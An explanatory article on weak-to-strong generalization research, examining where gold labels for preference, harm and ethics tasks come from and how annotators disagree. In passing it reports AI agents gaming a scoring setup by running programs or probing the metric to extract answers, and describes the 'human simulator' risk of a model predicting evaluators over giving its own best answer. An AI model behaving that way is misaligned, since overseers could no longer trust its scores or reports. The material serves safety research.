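# Human judgments as ground truth in weak-to-strong experiments on preferences, harm and ethics

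## What does a weak-to-strong experiment measure, and what does it call ground truth?

In a weak-to-strong experiment, researchers train a large AI model on answers from a smaller, less capable one, then measure how far the large model outperforms the small one. The method comes from AI safety research. Developers today steer their models largely by having people read what a model has written and mark it as good or bad. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a future model writes a million lines of intricate code, human reviewers will have no reliable way to tell whether the code is safe to run, or even whether it does what the user asked for.

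Nobody can experiment on such a model yet, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a substitute in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). A small model takes the place of the human supervisor, and a large model takes the place of the superhuman system. The experimenters have an answer key, so they can measure how well the large model does under poor supervision. That measurement depends on what the key contains. The key for chess gives the best move in each position, but for tasks about helpfulness, harm or ethics it records answers from some group of people, or from a model standing in for them.

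### Labels, reward models and human feedback

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on examples of one task. Each example pairs an input with a label, which is the answer the model should give. A *gold label* is the label that an experiment treats as correct. *Ground truth* is the fact that the gold label is supposed to record. A misprint in an answer key makes the gold label wrong but doesn't change the ground truth. Burns and colleagues use "ground truth" for the labels themselves, while *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a later paper on preference data, uses "gold labels".

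For much of what people want from an assistant, such as advice, nobody can list the correct replies in advance. Developers therefore show a person two replies to the same message and ask which is better or less harmful. The recorded choice is called a *preference label*.

A *reward model* turns a pile of such choices into a score. It takes a message and a reply as input and gives one number as output. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the usual recipe, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

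P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ is the function 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring reply about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the replies people chose more probable. The formula includes the message and the reply, but not who is choosing.

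The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point. Burns and colleagues measure only how often a reward model gives the higher score to the reply the labeller picked, and do not go on to RLHF.

### Three models and one ratio

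The experiment needs a task with gold labels and two pretrained models of different sizes. For the language tasks and the reward models, the researchers split the labelled data in half. They fine-tune the small model on the gold labels of the first half to create the *weak supervisor*, which does better than chance at the task but makes many mistakes.

Next they set aside the gold labels for the second half and have the weak supervisor predict new ones, called *weak labels*. On yes-or-no tasks these are probabilities, so a weak label of 0.7 means the supervisor gives "yes" a 70% probability. They then fine-tune the large model on the weak labels to produce the *strong student*.

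Finally, the researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on gold labels to produce the *strong ceiling*. Burns and colleagues say its performance intuitively corresponds to "everything the strong model knows" about the task.

All three models then sit the same test, and the *performance gap recovered* (PGR) summarises the outcome:

PGR = (student accuracy − weak accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy)

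Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test items right, the strong student 70% and the strong ceiling 80%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, and the student has closed 10 of them, so the PGR is 0.5. It would be 0 if the student only matched its supervisor, and 1 if the student trained on weak labels did as well as it would have when trained on gold ones.

This design uses gold labels to train the weak supervisor, to train the ceiling model, and to score the test, so any peculiarity in them affects every term of the ratio. Burns and colleagues point out that nobody would have such labels for the superhuman tasks in the analogy, but they use them in the experiment so that they can measure performance.

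The experimenters think a student can outperform the supervisor whose answers it learns from because the large model has already picked up most of what the task requires during pretraining. A model that can write complicated code, for example, presumably also represents whether the code does what the user asked. On this view, the weak labels don't have to teach the model anything new, only indicate which of the things it already represents the experimenters want. It is just as conceivable that the student could learn to predict the supervisor's answers, mistakes included. If the supervisors were people, as in the case the analogy stands for, the student would then be a *human simulator*, a model that predicts what a human evaluator would say instead of reporting its own best answer.

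### What Burns and colleagues found

The experiment used base models from the GPT-4 family spanning seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. In the results, "GPT-2-level" means a small model from this family that is about as capable as GPT-2.

The first group of tasks consisted of 22 public language data sets on commonsense reasoning, science, sentiment, ethics and other subjects, converted into yes-or-no questions with about as many yeses as noes. Students beat their supervisors in almost every case. With a GPT-2-level supervisor and GPT-4 as the student, plain fine-tuning typically recovered about half of the gap. The share varied with the pairing, and for the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median across the tasks was nearer 25%.

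A change in the training objective lifted that median to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues call it an auxiliary *confidence loss*. In plain fine-tuning the training target for each item is the weak label. The confidence loss replaces it with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own rounded prediction, climbs from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. After that, if an item has a weak label of 0.4 and the student predicts 0.8, the prediction rounds to 1 and the target becomes 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85. Training then pushes the student towards yes on an item that the supervisor labelled no. The cut-off for rounding is adjusted so that half of each batch counts as yes, which uses the fact that the classes are balanced. The formula strengthens the student's existing predictions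 whether or not they are right, and on these 22 data sets they mostly agreed with the gold labels.

How much a student gains depends heavily on what kind of mistakes its supervisor makes. In one small experiment on science questions, Burns and colleagues built supervisors whose predictions the student could reproduce exactly, and the student hardly improved on them. They then made weak labels of the same accuracy by flipping gold labels at random. The student became much more accurate than these labels, because random errors, called *label noise*, are unrelated to an item's content and leave no pattern to copy. In another test, they wrote the supervisor's prediction into every prompt, which made it trivial to copy. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. This matters for the analogy because future models will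 probably be very good at predicting people, whereas a present-day student has had no special practice at predicting a small language model. Burns and colleagues say this difference may inflate their results.

In the chess task, the models received the moves of a game up to a critical position and had to give the next move. The PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and passed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, it fell as the student grew. Results improved with bootstrapping, in which a small model supervised a slightly larger one, which then supervised a larger one, and so on up to the largest.

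Results were poorest on the preference labels used for ChatGPT's reward models, the task closest to what AI companies do. Students recovered roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were close in size. The confidence loss did not help; OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, says that it "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data". Generative fine-tuning and early stopping on ground truth did help. Generative fine-tuning, which trains the large model on the text of the conversations and replies without any information about which reply people preferred, increased the share of the gap recovered by about 10 to 20 percentage points. Early stopping on ground truth, which halts training when accuracy on the gold test labels peaks, typically added about 5 points. With both methods, students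 recovered 30 to 40% of the gap.

That last figure should be discounted because early stopping on ground truth uses the correct labels to decide when to stop training. Burns and colleagues call this cheating and report the result only to show what a better stopping rule might achieve. In the conference version, published under the same title, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) still list reward modelling among the limitations, with poor performance "even with our best methods". They leave open why it lagged so far behind the language tasks, and noise in the preference labels is one possible reason among several.

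At least one of these low results has since improved a great deal. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The task was again to predict preference labels on chat replies, but with public data sets and much smaller models. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods by hand and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days. However, they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set was no longer truly unseen. When the team tried one of the agents' best methods on Anthropic's production data with Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, says the problem was chosen for its "single, objective measure of success".

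### Three kinds of correct answer

PGR is objective in the sense that anyone who computes it from the same predictions and labels will get the same number. What it measures depends on the gold labels, which differ a good deal from task to task.

The chess puzzles come from the website Lichess, by way of a data set that *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) introduced. Lichess ran the chess engine Stockfish over 200 million games between its users and extracted positions from them. The gold label is what *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (2021) calls the "unique best next move" according to the engine, and *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) notes that the player has only one winning move at each step. One of the easy puzzles that Burns and colleagues print has the label Qxc1+. Black's queen takes a rook and gives check;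 if White's bishop takes the queen, Black's remaining rook mates on e1. Anybody with a board can confirm that Qxc1+ wins, regardless of which move other players prefer.

There is also a difference in chess between the moves people play and the right moves. The pretraining data contained games by players rated 1800 or higher, including their mistakes, but the correct answer to each puzzle is the best move. A model that imitated those players would fail puzzles where they tend to make mistakes.

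Science questions depend more on people, since people write them. SciQ, one of the 22 language data sets, holds 13,700 multiple-choice questions. Welbl, Liu and Gardner (2017), in *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions*, collected them from paid online workers who had science texts in front of them. *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (2018) describes a stricter procedure for OpenBookQA, another of the 22. A worker received a science fact and wrote a question around it with one correct answer and three wrong ones. Five new workers then tried the question, and it went forward only if at least four of them got it right. Those five could keep a question out of the data set but couldn't change its correct answer, which came from the fact. Such data surely still contains mistakes, but it is clear what would count as one.

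In the reward modelling task, each item consists of a conversation and two replies. Burns and colleagues set the gold label to 1 if the labeller preferred the second reply and 0 otherwise. For example, a user might ask how to tell a friend that his novel is bad, and the labeller might prefer a gentle reply to a blunt one. Sometimes a second person could check the label against a fact, as when one of the replies gets a sum wrong. Often, though, the label records only the labeller's choice, and there is no engine or textbook to check it against. Later papers still use the language of ground truth. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), for example, calls the preferred reply the "ground-truth chosen response".

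The way the Anthropic agents cheated also shows this difference. On a coding task where they had to predict whether a program was correct, they wrote tests, ran the programs and read off the answers, using neither the weak supervisor nor the strong student. Wen and colleagues chose the chat preference data for the main search because it resisted hacking. An agent can't run a pair of chat replies to get the answer. On yes-or-no tasks, an agent could still extract the gold label by changing its answer on a single item and watching whether the PGR went up. A preference item with no checkable fact in it has no answer to find other than that label.

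Burns and colleagues score all of these tasks, including the four ethics tasks among the 22 language data sets, by accuracy against the gold label. In a side experiment that used prompts instead of fine-tuning, they wrote a short instruction for each of several tasks. They told the model to output a 1 on SciQ if the answer is correct, and on the justice task if the statement "is correct or just". This wording is unobjectionable as a way to get a 1 or a 0 from a model, but it implies that an answer key can settle whether something is just in the same way that it settles whether an answer is correct.

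One can read a preference label modestly, as a record that this labeller chose this reply. The label then has a ground truth that a model can get right or wrong, but the perfect student is a human simulator. Predicting human choices is the whole test on this reading, whereas in chess a model loses marks for predicting them where people choose badly. One can also read the label more ambitiously, as evidence of which reply really is better. It can then be mistaken, and it matters which *annotator population* gave it, meaning the people whose judgments supply the gold labels and the instructions they worked under. Another population might have labelled some items differently, for reasons other than carelessness. These are *contested items*, and it is disputed whether any fact exists for their gold labels to record.

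A PGR of 0.9 in chess shows that weak supervision brought out most of the large model's ability to find winning moves. On helpfulness, harm or ethics, the same PGR could mean either that weak supervision brought out a grasp of what is helpful, harmful or wrong, or that the model became very good at giving the answers of one group of people who worked under one set of instructions. If those answers are the only ground truth, the score is the same in both cases.

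## Who produced the gold labels in experiments on preferences, harm and ethics?

Some of these gold labels come from a single online worker during a chat, some from several workers who had to agree, and some from another AI model. Weak-to-strong studies tend to call all of them ground truth or human preferences. Finding out whose judgment a student has recovered requires checking the original datasets for who gave the labels and what they were asked.

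### OpenAI's ChatGPT comparisons

Outsiders know least about the labels that are closest to commercial practice. Burns and colleagues took their reward modelling data from a proprietary mixture of the datasets used to train ChatGPT's reward models. They describe the format of the data but do not say who the labellers were, what instructions they had, or whether more than one labeller judged each pair of responses.

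For details of reward models, Burns and colleagues refer readers to the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that also learned from people's comparisons. InstructGPT's labellers are the nearest documented case, but ChatGPT's may have been different people with different instructions. Students recovered only about a tenth of the gap on this task, and nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the labellers had disagreed among themselves or whether the instructions varied between datasets in the mixture.

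### The four ETHICS tasks

The ethics tasks come from ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues built it to measure how well language models predict widespread moral judgments (*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, 2020). Collin Burns is also the first author of the weak-to-strong paper. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, wrote most of the scenarios. They were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain, and had to pass a qualification test first.

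The worker who writes an item usually writes its answer too. In the Justice task, the worker describes how a character normally treats another person, then gives two reasonable and two unreasonable explanations for treating that person differently. Other Justice items are claims about what somebody deserves. Deontology items cover excuses and the duties that come with a role. If someone asks a character to walk the dog, a reasonable excuse is that the dog had a walk half an hour ago, and an unreasonable one is that the neighbours don't walk theirs. In one Virtue item, Eric holds a lift door with his foot for a man running towards it. The correct trait is "polite", and other workers supplied the incorrect ones, which are "rude", "mad", "shy" and "fearful". Utilitarianism items pair two scenarios to be ranked by pleasantness, such as biting into an apple that turns out sour and biting into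 a laundry pod.

Several of these questions asked workers to predict what other people would say instead of giving their own moral view. Annotators marked a justification as reasonable if they could easily imagine an everyday reasonable person offering it in usual circumstances. For Utilitarianism, workers ranked the scenarios from the perspective of a typical person from the US, regardless of where they lived or what they liked themselves. The gold labels for these questions therefore come from the same kind of prediction that a human simulator makes.

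This detail is easy to lose in later work. In a side experiment with prompts, Burns and colleagues told the model to answer 1 on Deontology if the excuse "is valid" and on Virtue if the judgement "is correct". But an excuse that a reasonable person might plausibly make is not always valid.

Hendrycks and colleagues then had several other workers relabel each example, and threw out scenarios with low agreement. For Utilitarianism, a separate group ranked the scenarios again, and the researchers removed any set with substantial disagreement. They wanted clear-cut examples, not moral dilemmas. For example, "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, even though a firefighter might have a good reason to do it.

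So most items that divided workers from these three countries had been removed from the dataset before any weak-to-strong experiment began. Hendrycks and colleagues separately collected about 1,000 contentious examples from long Reddit posts where users disagreed about whether the poster was in the wrong. Those examples belong to Commonsense Morality, a fifth part of ETHICS that Burns and colleagues did not use. It is the only part that asks directly whether someone clearly should not have done what they did.

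Burns and colleagues made two more changes that affect how the scores can be interpreted. They balanced the yeses and noes in each task, which for Virtue means discarding most of the wrong traits, since only one of the five in each item fits. They also hid the names of the 22 language datasets in their plots, for confidentiality, and numbered them in random order. Readers can't tell which curves belong to the four ethics tasks, so they can't compare the students' results on ethics with their results on science questions, such as those in SciQ.

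### Anthropic's HH-RLHF

Several later studies use HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preference labels. "HH" stands for "helpful" and "harmless". In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wanted to test a training method and chose not to define either word, mostly letting the workers who labeled the data interpret both "as they see fit".

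Bai and colleagues invited US-based MTurk workers who held the site's "Masters" qualification, and hired others through Upwork, a site for freelancers. Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. The researchers reviewed only these prolific workers' conversations and kept on the workers whose writing was sophisticated and varied. They guessed that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also tend to be good judges of a reply. They did not select workers for agreement with one another or with the researchers, and a later check found that workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time on average.

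The "select" group had about 30 people, half from Upwork and half from MTurk. The MTurk half supplied 80 to 85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week, partly because MTurk pays by the task, which rewards quick conversations. The researchers talked with the group every day on Slack, giving guidance and discussing difficult cases, so the labels are not 30 independent opinions. A second group of MTurk workers mainly did the harmlessness task, on a less regular schedule, so some of the harmlessness labels probably come from people who received less guidance.

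Bai and colleagues also tried MTurk's general and international workforce. They found the data considerably worse in spot checks but did not study it systematically. It is impossible to tell from spot checks whether some of the apparent drop in quality came from differences in what people found helpful or harmful.

For the helpfulness half, workers asked the assistant for help with any task they liked and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. The instructions asked them to consider whether a reply was a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to help. Someone in a difficult personal situation might need empathy, while someone with a practical question probably wants a short answer. The researchers told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check facts. Workers often preferred replies with links that didn't work, so those labels can be wrong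 by the workers' own standards. Late in the project, Upwork workers could also edit a reply, and the dataset then stored the edited version as the better one, assuming the edit had improved it. This affected less than 10% of the final batch.

Bai and colleagues report about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, which cover three generations of models, and about 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. All but about 2,000 of the harmlessness comparisons are between replies from the project's first model, so a reward model trained on them gets few examples of how a better assistant might go wrong.

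### From the worker's screen to the binary label

Harmlessness labels begin with *red teaming*, in which workers try to get an AI assistant to cause harm. The task instructions tell them to make the assistant behave badly and say obnoxious, offensive and harmful things. Workers choose the topics themselves. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic's fuller account of the method, reports that the instructions encouraged workers to stay within their own tolerance for upsetting material. Topics that no worker cared to raise, or that every worker found too unpleasant, therefore have no labels.

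Suppose the worker asks for the best time of day to rob a small bank. Reply A declines, and reply B suggests lunchtime, when there are fewer staff. The worker has to choose the *more harmful* reply and can indicate how strong the preference is. The worker firmly picks B. Reply B then becomes part of the conversation, and the worker writes the next message. A typical conversation yields about four comparisons, and each choice moves it in a more harmful direction. Bai and colleagues later thought this was probably a poor way to teach good behaviour, and recommended that others have workers choose the better reply.

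Harmlessness labels come from reversing the worker's choice. If the worker picks reply B as the worse of two, reply A counts as preferred, even though no one said A was good. A may be curt or useless, and in other pairs both replies may be harmful, or neither.

Next, Bai and colleagues discarded the strength of the preferences. They left out every pair on which the worker expressed the weakest available preference and weighted the rest equally, with no ties. A firm choice between a refusal and advice for bank robbers therefore counts as much as a fairly mild choice between two clumsy refusals.

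The label also doesn't record why a worker chose it. One worker may choose B because it would help a robber, and another because it sounds so cheerful about doing so. A third, who has been told to make the assistant misbehave, may choose B because it seems the more promising reply to build on. All three produce the same label, so a model trained on it must infer which feature of the text mattered.

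In HH-RLHF, the worker who wrote the messages also made the choice, so each label reflects one person's judgment and there was no disagreement to discard. Bai and colleagues tried having workers review each other's conversations, but workers who often took on difficult subjects got lower agreement scores as a result, and the reviews were a poor guide to conversation quality. A question that divides people therefore stays in HH-RLHF with one worker's answer, whereas it would probably have been dropped from ETHICS.

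The weak-to-strong experiment on this data in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* reintroduces degrees of preference, but they come from the supervisor's scores. The weak labels are probabilities that express how far apart those scores are for the two replies. The supervisor had no data on how strongly the worker preferred one reply to the other.

### Labels that no person gave

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* groups its datasets into helpful ones (HelpSteer3, UltraFeedback and the helpful half of HH-RLHF) and harmless ones (PKU-SafeRLHF, RAIL and the other half of HH-RLHF). The paper notes that each dataset has its own annotation protocol, but it treats all their labels as gold in the same way.

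The preferences in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4's ratings. A supervisor trained on them learns to predict GPT-4's preferences, and a student with a PGR of 1 predicts them as well as a strong model of the same size trained on them directly. Human judgment influences the ratings indirectly, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 on human feedback, but the ratings also depend on how GPT-4 interpreted that feedback and the rating instructions. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) also use UltraFeedback in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*. They compare their method with a baseline called "Human", which they describe as training on annotations that people provided, but the annotations in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4.

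*Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar slip with harmlessness. It tested whether a strong student behaves well where its supervisor knows the answer and badly where the supervisor doesn't. The gold labels came from CAI-Harmless, which the paper calls an improved version of HH-RLHF, with replies chosen and rejected "by humans". But CAI stands for Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a list of principles (the constitution) and a model applies them to replies. The labels therefore reflect the judgment of the people who wrote the principles and of the model that interpreted them. They may also reflect some crowdworkers' judgment because, as Burns and colleagues note, Constitutional AI still starts with training on human feedback.

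Yang and colleagues used 4,000 pairs to train the models on these gold labels, 4,000 for the weak labels and 4,000 for the test. They also counted a model as knowing the answer to an item if, after training on gold labels, it gave the gold reply a probability of at least 75%. A model that confidently and consistently disagreed with the constitution would therefore be counted as not knowing the answer. In one version of the experiment, they added 4,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF to create a conflict of goals. This also set labels based on the preferences of Anthropic's workers against labels that a model produced from a list of principles.

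In other cases the gold standard is a classifier's score. In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, Ye, Xiao and Hui (2025) trained models to continue a text without becoming toxic. They used Perspective API, an automatic scoring service from Google, to select training texts with toxicity scores below 0.5 and to score the models' continuations. The weak model's continuations averaged 0.259, the student's 0.222 and the ceiling's 0.200. By the usual formula, the student recovered 63% of the gap. Ye and colleagues list 0.373, which is the share it did *not* recover. The scores indirectly reflect the judgments of whoever labelled the comments that Google used to train Perspective API.

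Ye and colleagues needed safe and unsafe prompts for their safety task. Existing datasets had too few safe ones, so the team asked ChatGPT to write safe and useful prompts, 100 at a time. The final set held 6,421 unsafe prompts and 5,047 safe ones. ChatGPT's prompts were labelled "safe" because it had been asked for safe prompts, so no one had to judge them. These labels are probably nearly all correct, but a model could also get many of them right by recognising ChatGPT's style.

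| Dataset | Question behind the label | Who or what answered | Merging and filtering | Weak-to-strong studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT comparisons | Which of two replies is better? | OpenAI's labellers | A mixture of several internal datasets | Burns and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF, helpful | Which reply is more helpful and honest? | US-based MTurk workers and Upwork freelancers, with about 80% of the data from about 20 people | One worker per pair; no ties or very weak preferences | *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*; Afzali and colleagues; Yang and colleagues |
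| HH-RLHF, harmless | Which reply is more harmful? | The same pool, plus a second group of MTurk workers | As above, with the choice turned round | *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*; Afzali and colleagues |
| ETHICS, Justice | Could a reasonable person offer this justification or claim? | MTurk workers from the US, Canada and Great Britain | Several workers relabel each item; low agreement removes it | Burns and colleagues |
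| ETHICS, Deontology | Is this excuse or duty reasonable? | As for Justice | As for Justice | Burns and colleagues |
| ETHICS, Virtue | Does the character show this trait? | As for Justice | As for Justice | Burns and colleagues |
| ETHICS, Utilitarianism | Which scenario would a typical American find more pleasant? | As for Justice | Other workers rank again; substantial disagreement removes the set | Burns and colleagues |
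| UltraFeedback | How good is this reply? | GPT-4 | The higher-rated reply counts as preferred | *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*; Afzali and colleagues |
| CAI-Harmless | Which reply fits the written principles? | A language model | No human vote on the pair | Yang and colleagues |
| RealToxicityPrompts | How toxic is this text? | Perspective API | Training texts score below 0.5 | Ye and colleagues |

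A model can also come in at the very end, as the judge. Afzali and colleagues trained a weak model on part of the human labels in HH-RLHF, had it label the rest, and trained a stronger model on the result. They gave each pair a weight according to how sure the weak model was:

weight = 2 × (probability the weak model gives its preferred reply − 0.5)

A pair gets a weight of 0.8 if the weak model is 90% sure about it, and 0.1 if the model is 55% sure. The weighting restores something like the strength of preference that Bai and colleagues discarded, but it uses the weak model's confidence instead of the worker's. With human labels for only 30% of the data, the method beat training on human labels for all of it.

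The weak model's labels beat the human labels in HH-RLHF on a measure called *gold reward accuracy*. A ready-made reward model scores the trained model's replies from before and after preference training, and the measure is how often the later reply to a prompt scores higher. The workers who labelled HH-RLHF play no part in this scoring. Which set of labels counts as better for training therefore depends on the preferences of the people or models that labelled the reward model's training data.

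## When annotators disagree, is it error or a difference of values?

HH-RLHF stores one worker's choice for each pair of replies, so the data don't show which choices a second worker would have reversed. To find out, researchers give the same item to several people and count how often they differ, but working out why they differ is harder. If an annotator was tired, the gold label may be wrong and could be corrected, but if one annotator likes frankness and another likes tact, there may be no better label.

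### How often do annotators agree?

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two people give the same label. Bai and colleagues found 63% raw agreement between their workers and themselves, and OpenAI reported about 73% among its labellers in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT. Both figures are less impressive than they sound, because two people choosing at random between two replies would agree half the time.

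Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two annotators label the same 100 replies safe or harmful and agree on 80. If each calls half of the replies harmful, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so κ is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If each calls only 10 replies harmful, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and κ falls to about −0.11. Raw agreement is still 80%, but the annotators never call the same reply harmful. On preference pairs, where chance agreement is about 50%, the 63% agreement for HH-RLHF corresponds to a κ of 0.26 and the 73% for InstructGPT to 0.46.

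Later preference data look similar. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind two datasets previously released with only combined labels. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of replies with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. Agreement, measured by a κ that penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. On 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators disagreed about which reply was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out samples with high disagreement, much as ETHICS does.

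For harm labels, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, report a κ of 0.55. Their annotators judged whether a user's prompt was safe or harmful, and the researchers had picked prompts that an automatic classifier found difficult. κ depends on the rating scale and the mix of items, which makes it hard to compare across tasks, so this figure is weak evidence that people agree more about harm than about quality.

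### Four sources of disagreement

Carelessness is the easiest source of disagreement to recognise. In one conversation, an AI model answered a user by repeating the prompt word for word. The user scored this reply 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) suspect that the user had not read the reply properly when giving it 47. They found the example in PRISM, a large set of rated conversations from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024).

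Careful annotators can also disagree because they interpret the prompt or the criterion differently. One HelpSteer2 prompt is "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One reply describes in the first person how robust and scalable it is, while the other prints a server's command prompt and waits for input. Each reply makes sense under one interpretation of the prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the criterion "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Bai and colleagues let their workers interpret that word themselves, so some of the disagreement in HH-RLHF probably comes from different interpretations of it.

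Annotators can understand both the request and the replies and still disagree because their values differ. One MultiPref prompt is a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One reply rejects the idea, and the other offers some ways. Someone who objects to hitting animals and someone who doesn't will choose different replies, however clear the instructions are.

Finally, an annotator may have no settled preference. On three occasions, a PRISM participant saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100. The greeting is hard to misread, and the participant's opinion of it probably didn't change that much.

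Researchers can't tell from a single label whether error or a difference of values produced it, so they have to infer the cause. Zhang, Wang and colleagues drew up a list of ten causes from 100 disputed examples in each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Three of the team then classified new examples, each of which could have several causes. Length was the most common cause, playing a part in 38% of disputed MultiPref examples and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Unclear prompts played a part in 20% and 22%, and errors in a reply, which annotators can miss or judge more or less severely, in 14% and 24%. The team concludes that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes.

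That conclusion is convincing within limits, but a preference for short answers is hardly a moral one. Disagreements more closely related to harm were rarer, and their frequency depended on the dataset. Refusals on safety grounds contributed to 16% of the disputed examples in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2. The classification is also uncertain, since the three researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, with a κ just under 0.6.

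### Does disagreement follow who the annotators are?

Random errors should be unrelated to an annotator's politics or beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested whether ratings of toxic language are related to the annotator's politics or beliefs. 641 American MTurk workers rated the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, then answered questions about their attitudes. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swearwords.

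The more strongly workers endorsed racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts, with a correlation of −0.57 on a scale from −1 to 1. Racism ratings also correlated with the belief that hate speech does harm (0.53) and with conservative politics (−0.44). But conservatives and workers with high scores for racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, so they were not simply harder to offend. The workers' own race made less difference, with Black workers rating the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white workers 3.59.

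In a second study, which was more like ordinary data collection, six annotators rated each of 571 posts. Annotators who endorsed racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, but the link between lower ratings and support for offensive free speech was only borderline for racism and disappeared for offensiveness. Sap and colleagues also examined Perspective API, the scoring service that Ye and colleagues used as the gold standard for toxicity. On anti-Black posts, its scores agreed more with the ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs than with those of other annotators.

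In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues at Google (2023) looked for similar patterns in judgments of conversations where people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers recruited 123 US raters from several ethnic and age groups, and every rater judged the same 350 conversations on 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems. If a rater answered "yes" to any question about a conversation, their verdict counted as unsafe. The researchers discarded 19 raters for low-quality work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label.

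The 104 raters who remained answered "safe" about 60% of the time and "unsafe" 33% of the time. Some groups agreed among themselves more than others, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, while white raters had the highest share choosing the most popular answer.

The widest gap Aroyo and colleagues report is between the raters and Google's own safety experts. The majority verdict differed from the expert's on 34% of the conversations. The expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30%, while the reverse happened on only 4%. Each conversation had 104 votes, so random mistakes can't explain such a lopsided result, though a habit of clicking "no" might contribute. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere differences from rater error and poor task design. The breadth of the question may be part of the problem.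 In an example from *SimBench* (2025), which reuses a larger DICES dataset, a chatbot ends some small talk by telling the user they don't have to talk to it. Raters had to decide whether there was *any* reason to consider this unsafe.

Ratings also differ across countries, although this evidence is harder to interpret. For PRISM, 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models and scored the replies. Kirk and colleagues ranked the models from these scores and found that the order changed with the participants' location. Relative to the overall ranking, one small model lost seven places in Asia and another gained seven in Africa. Participants wrote their own prompts, so a model's rank also reflects what people in each region chose to ask. Rankings from samples of 100 people were noisy. But people's ratings still differed when their prompts were nearly identical, as when seven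 religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. Among US participants, even the most popular model had at best a 45% chance of being someone's first choice out of four.

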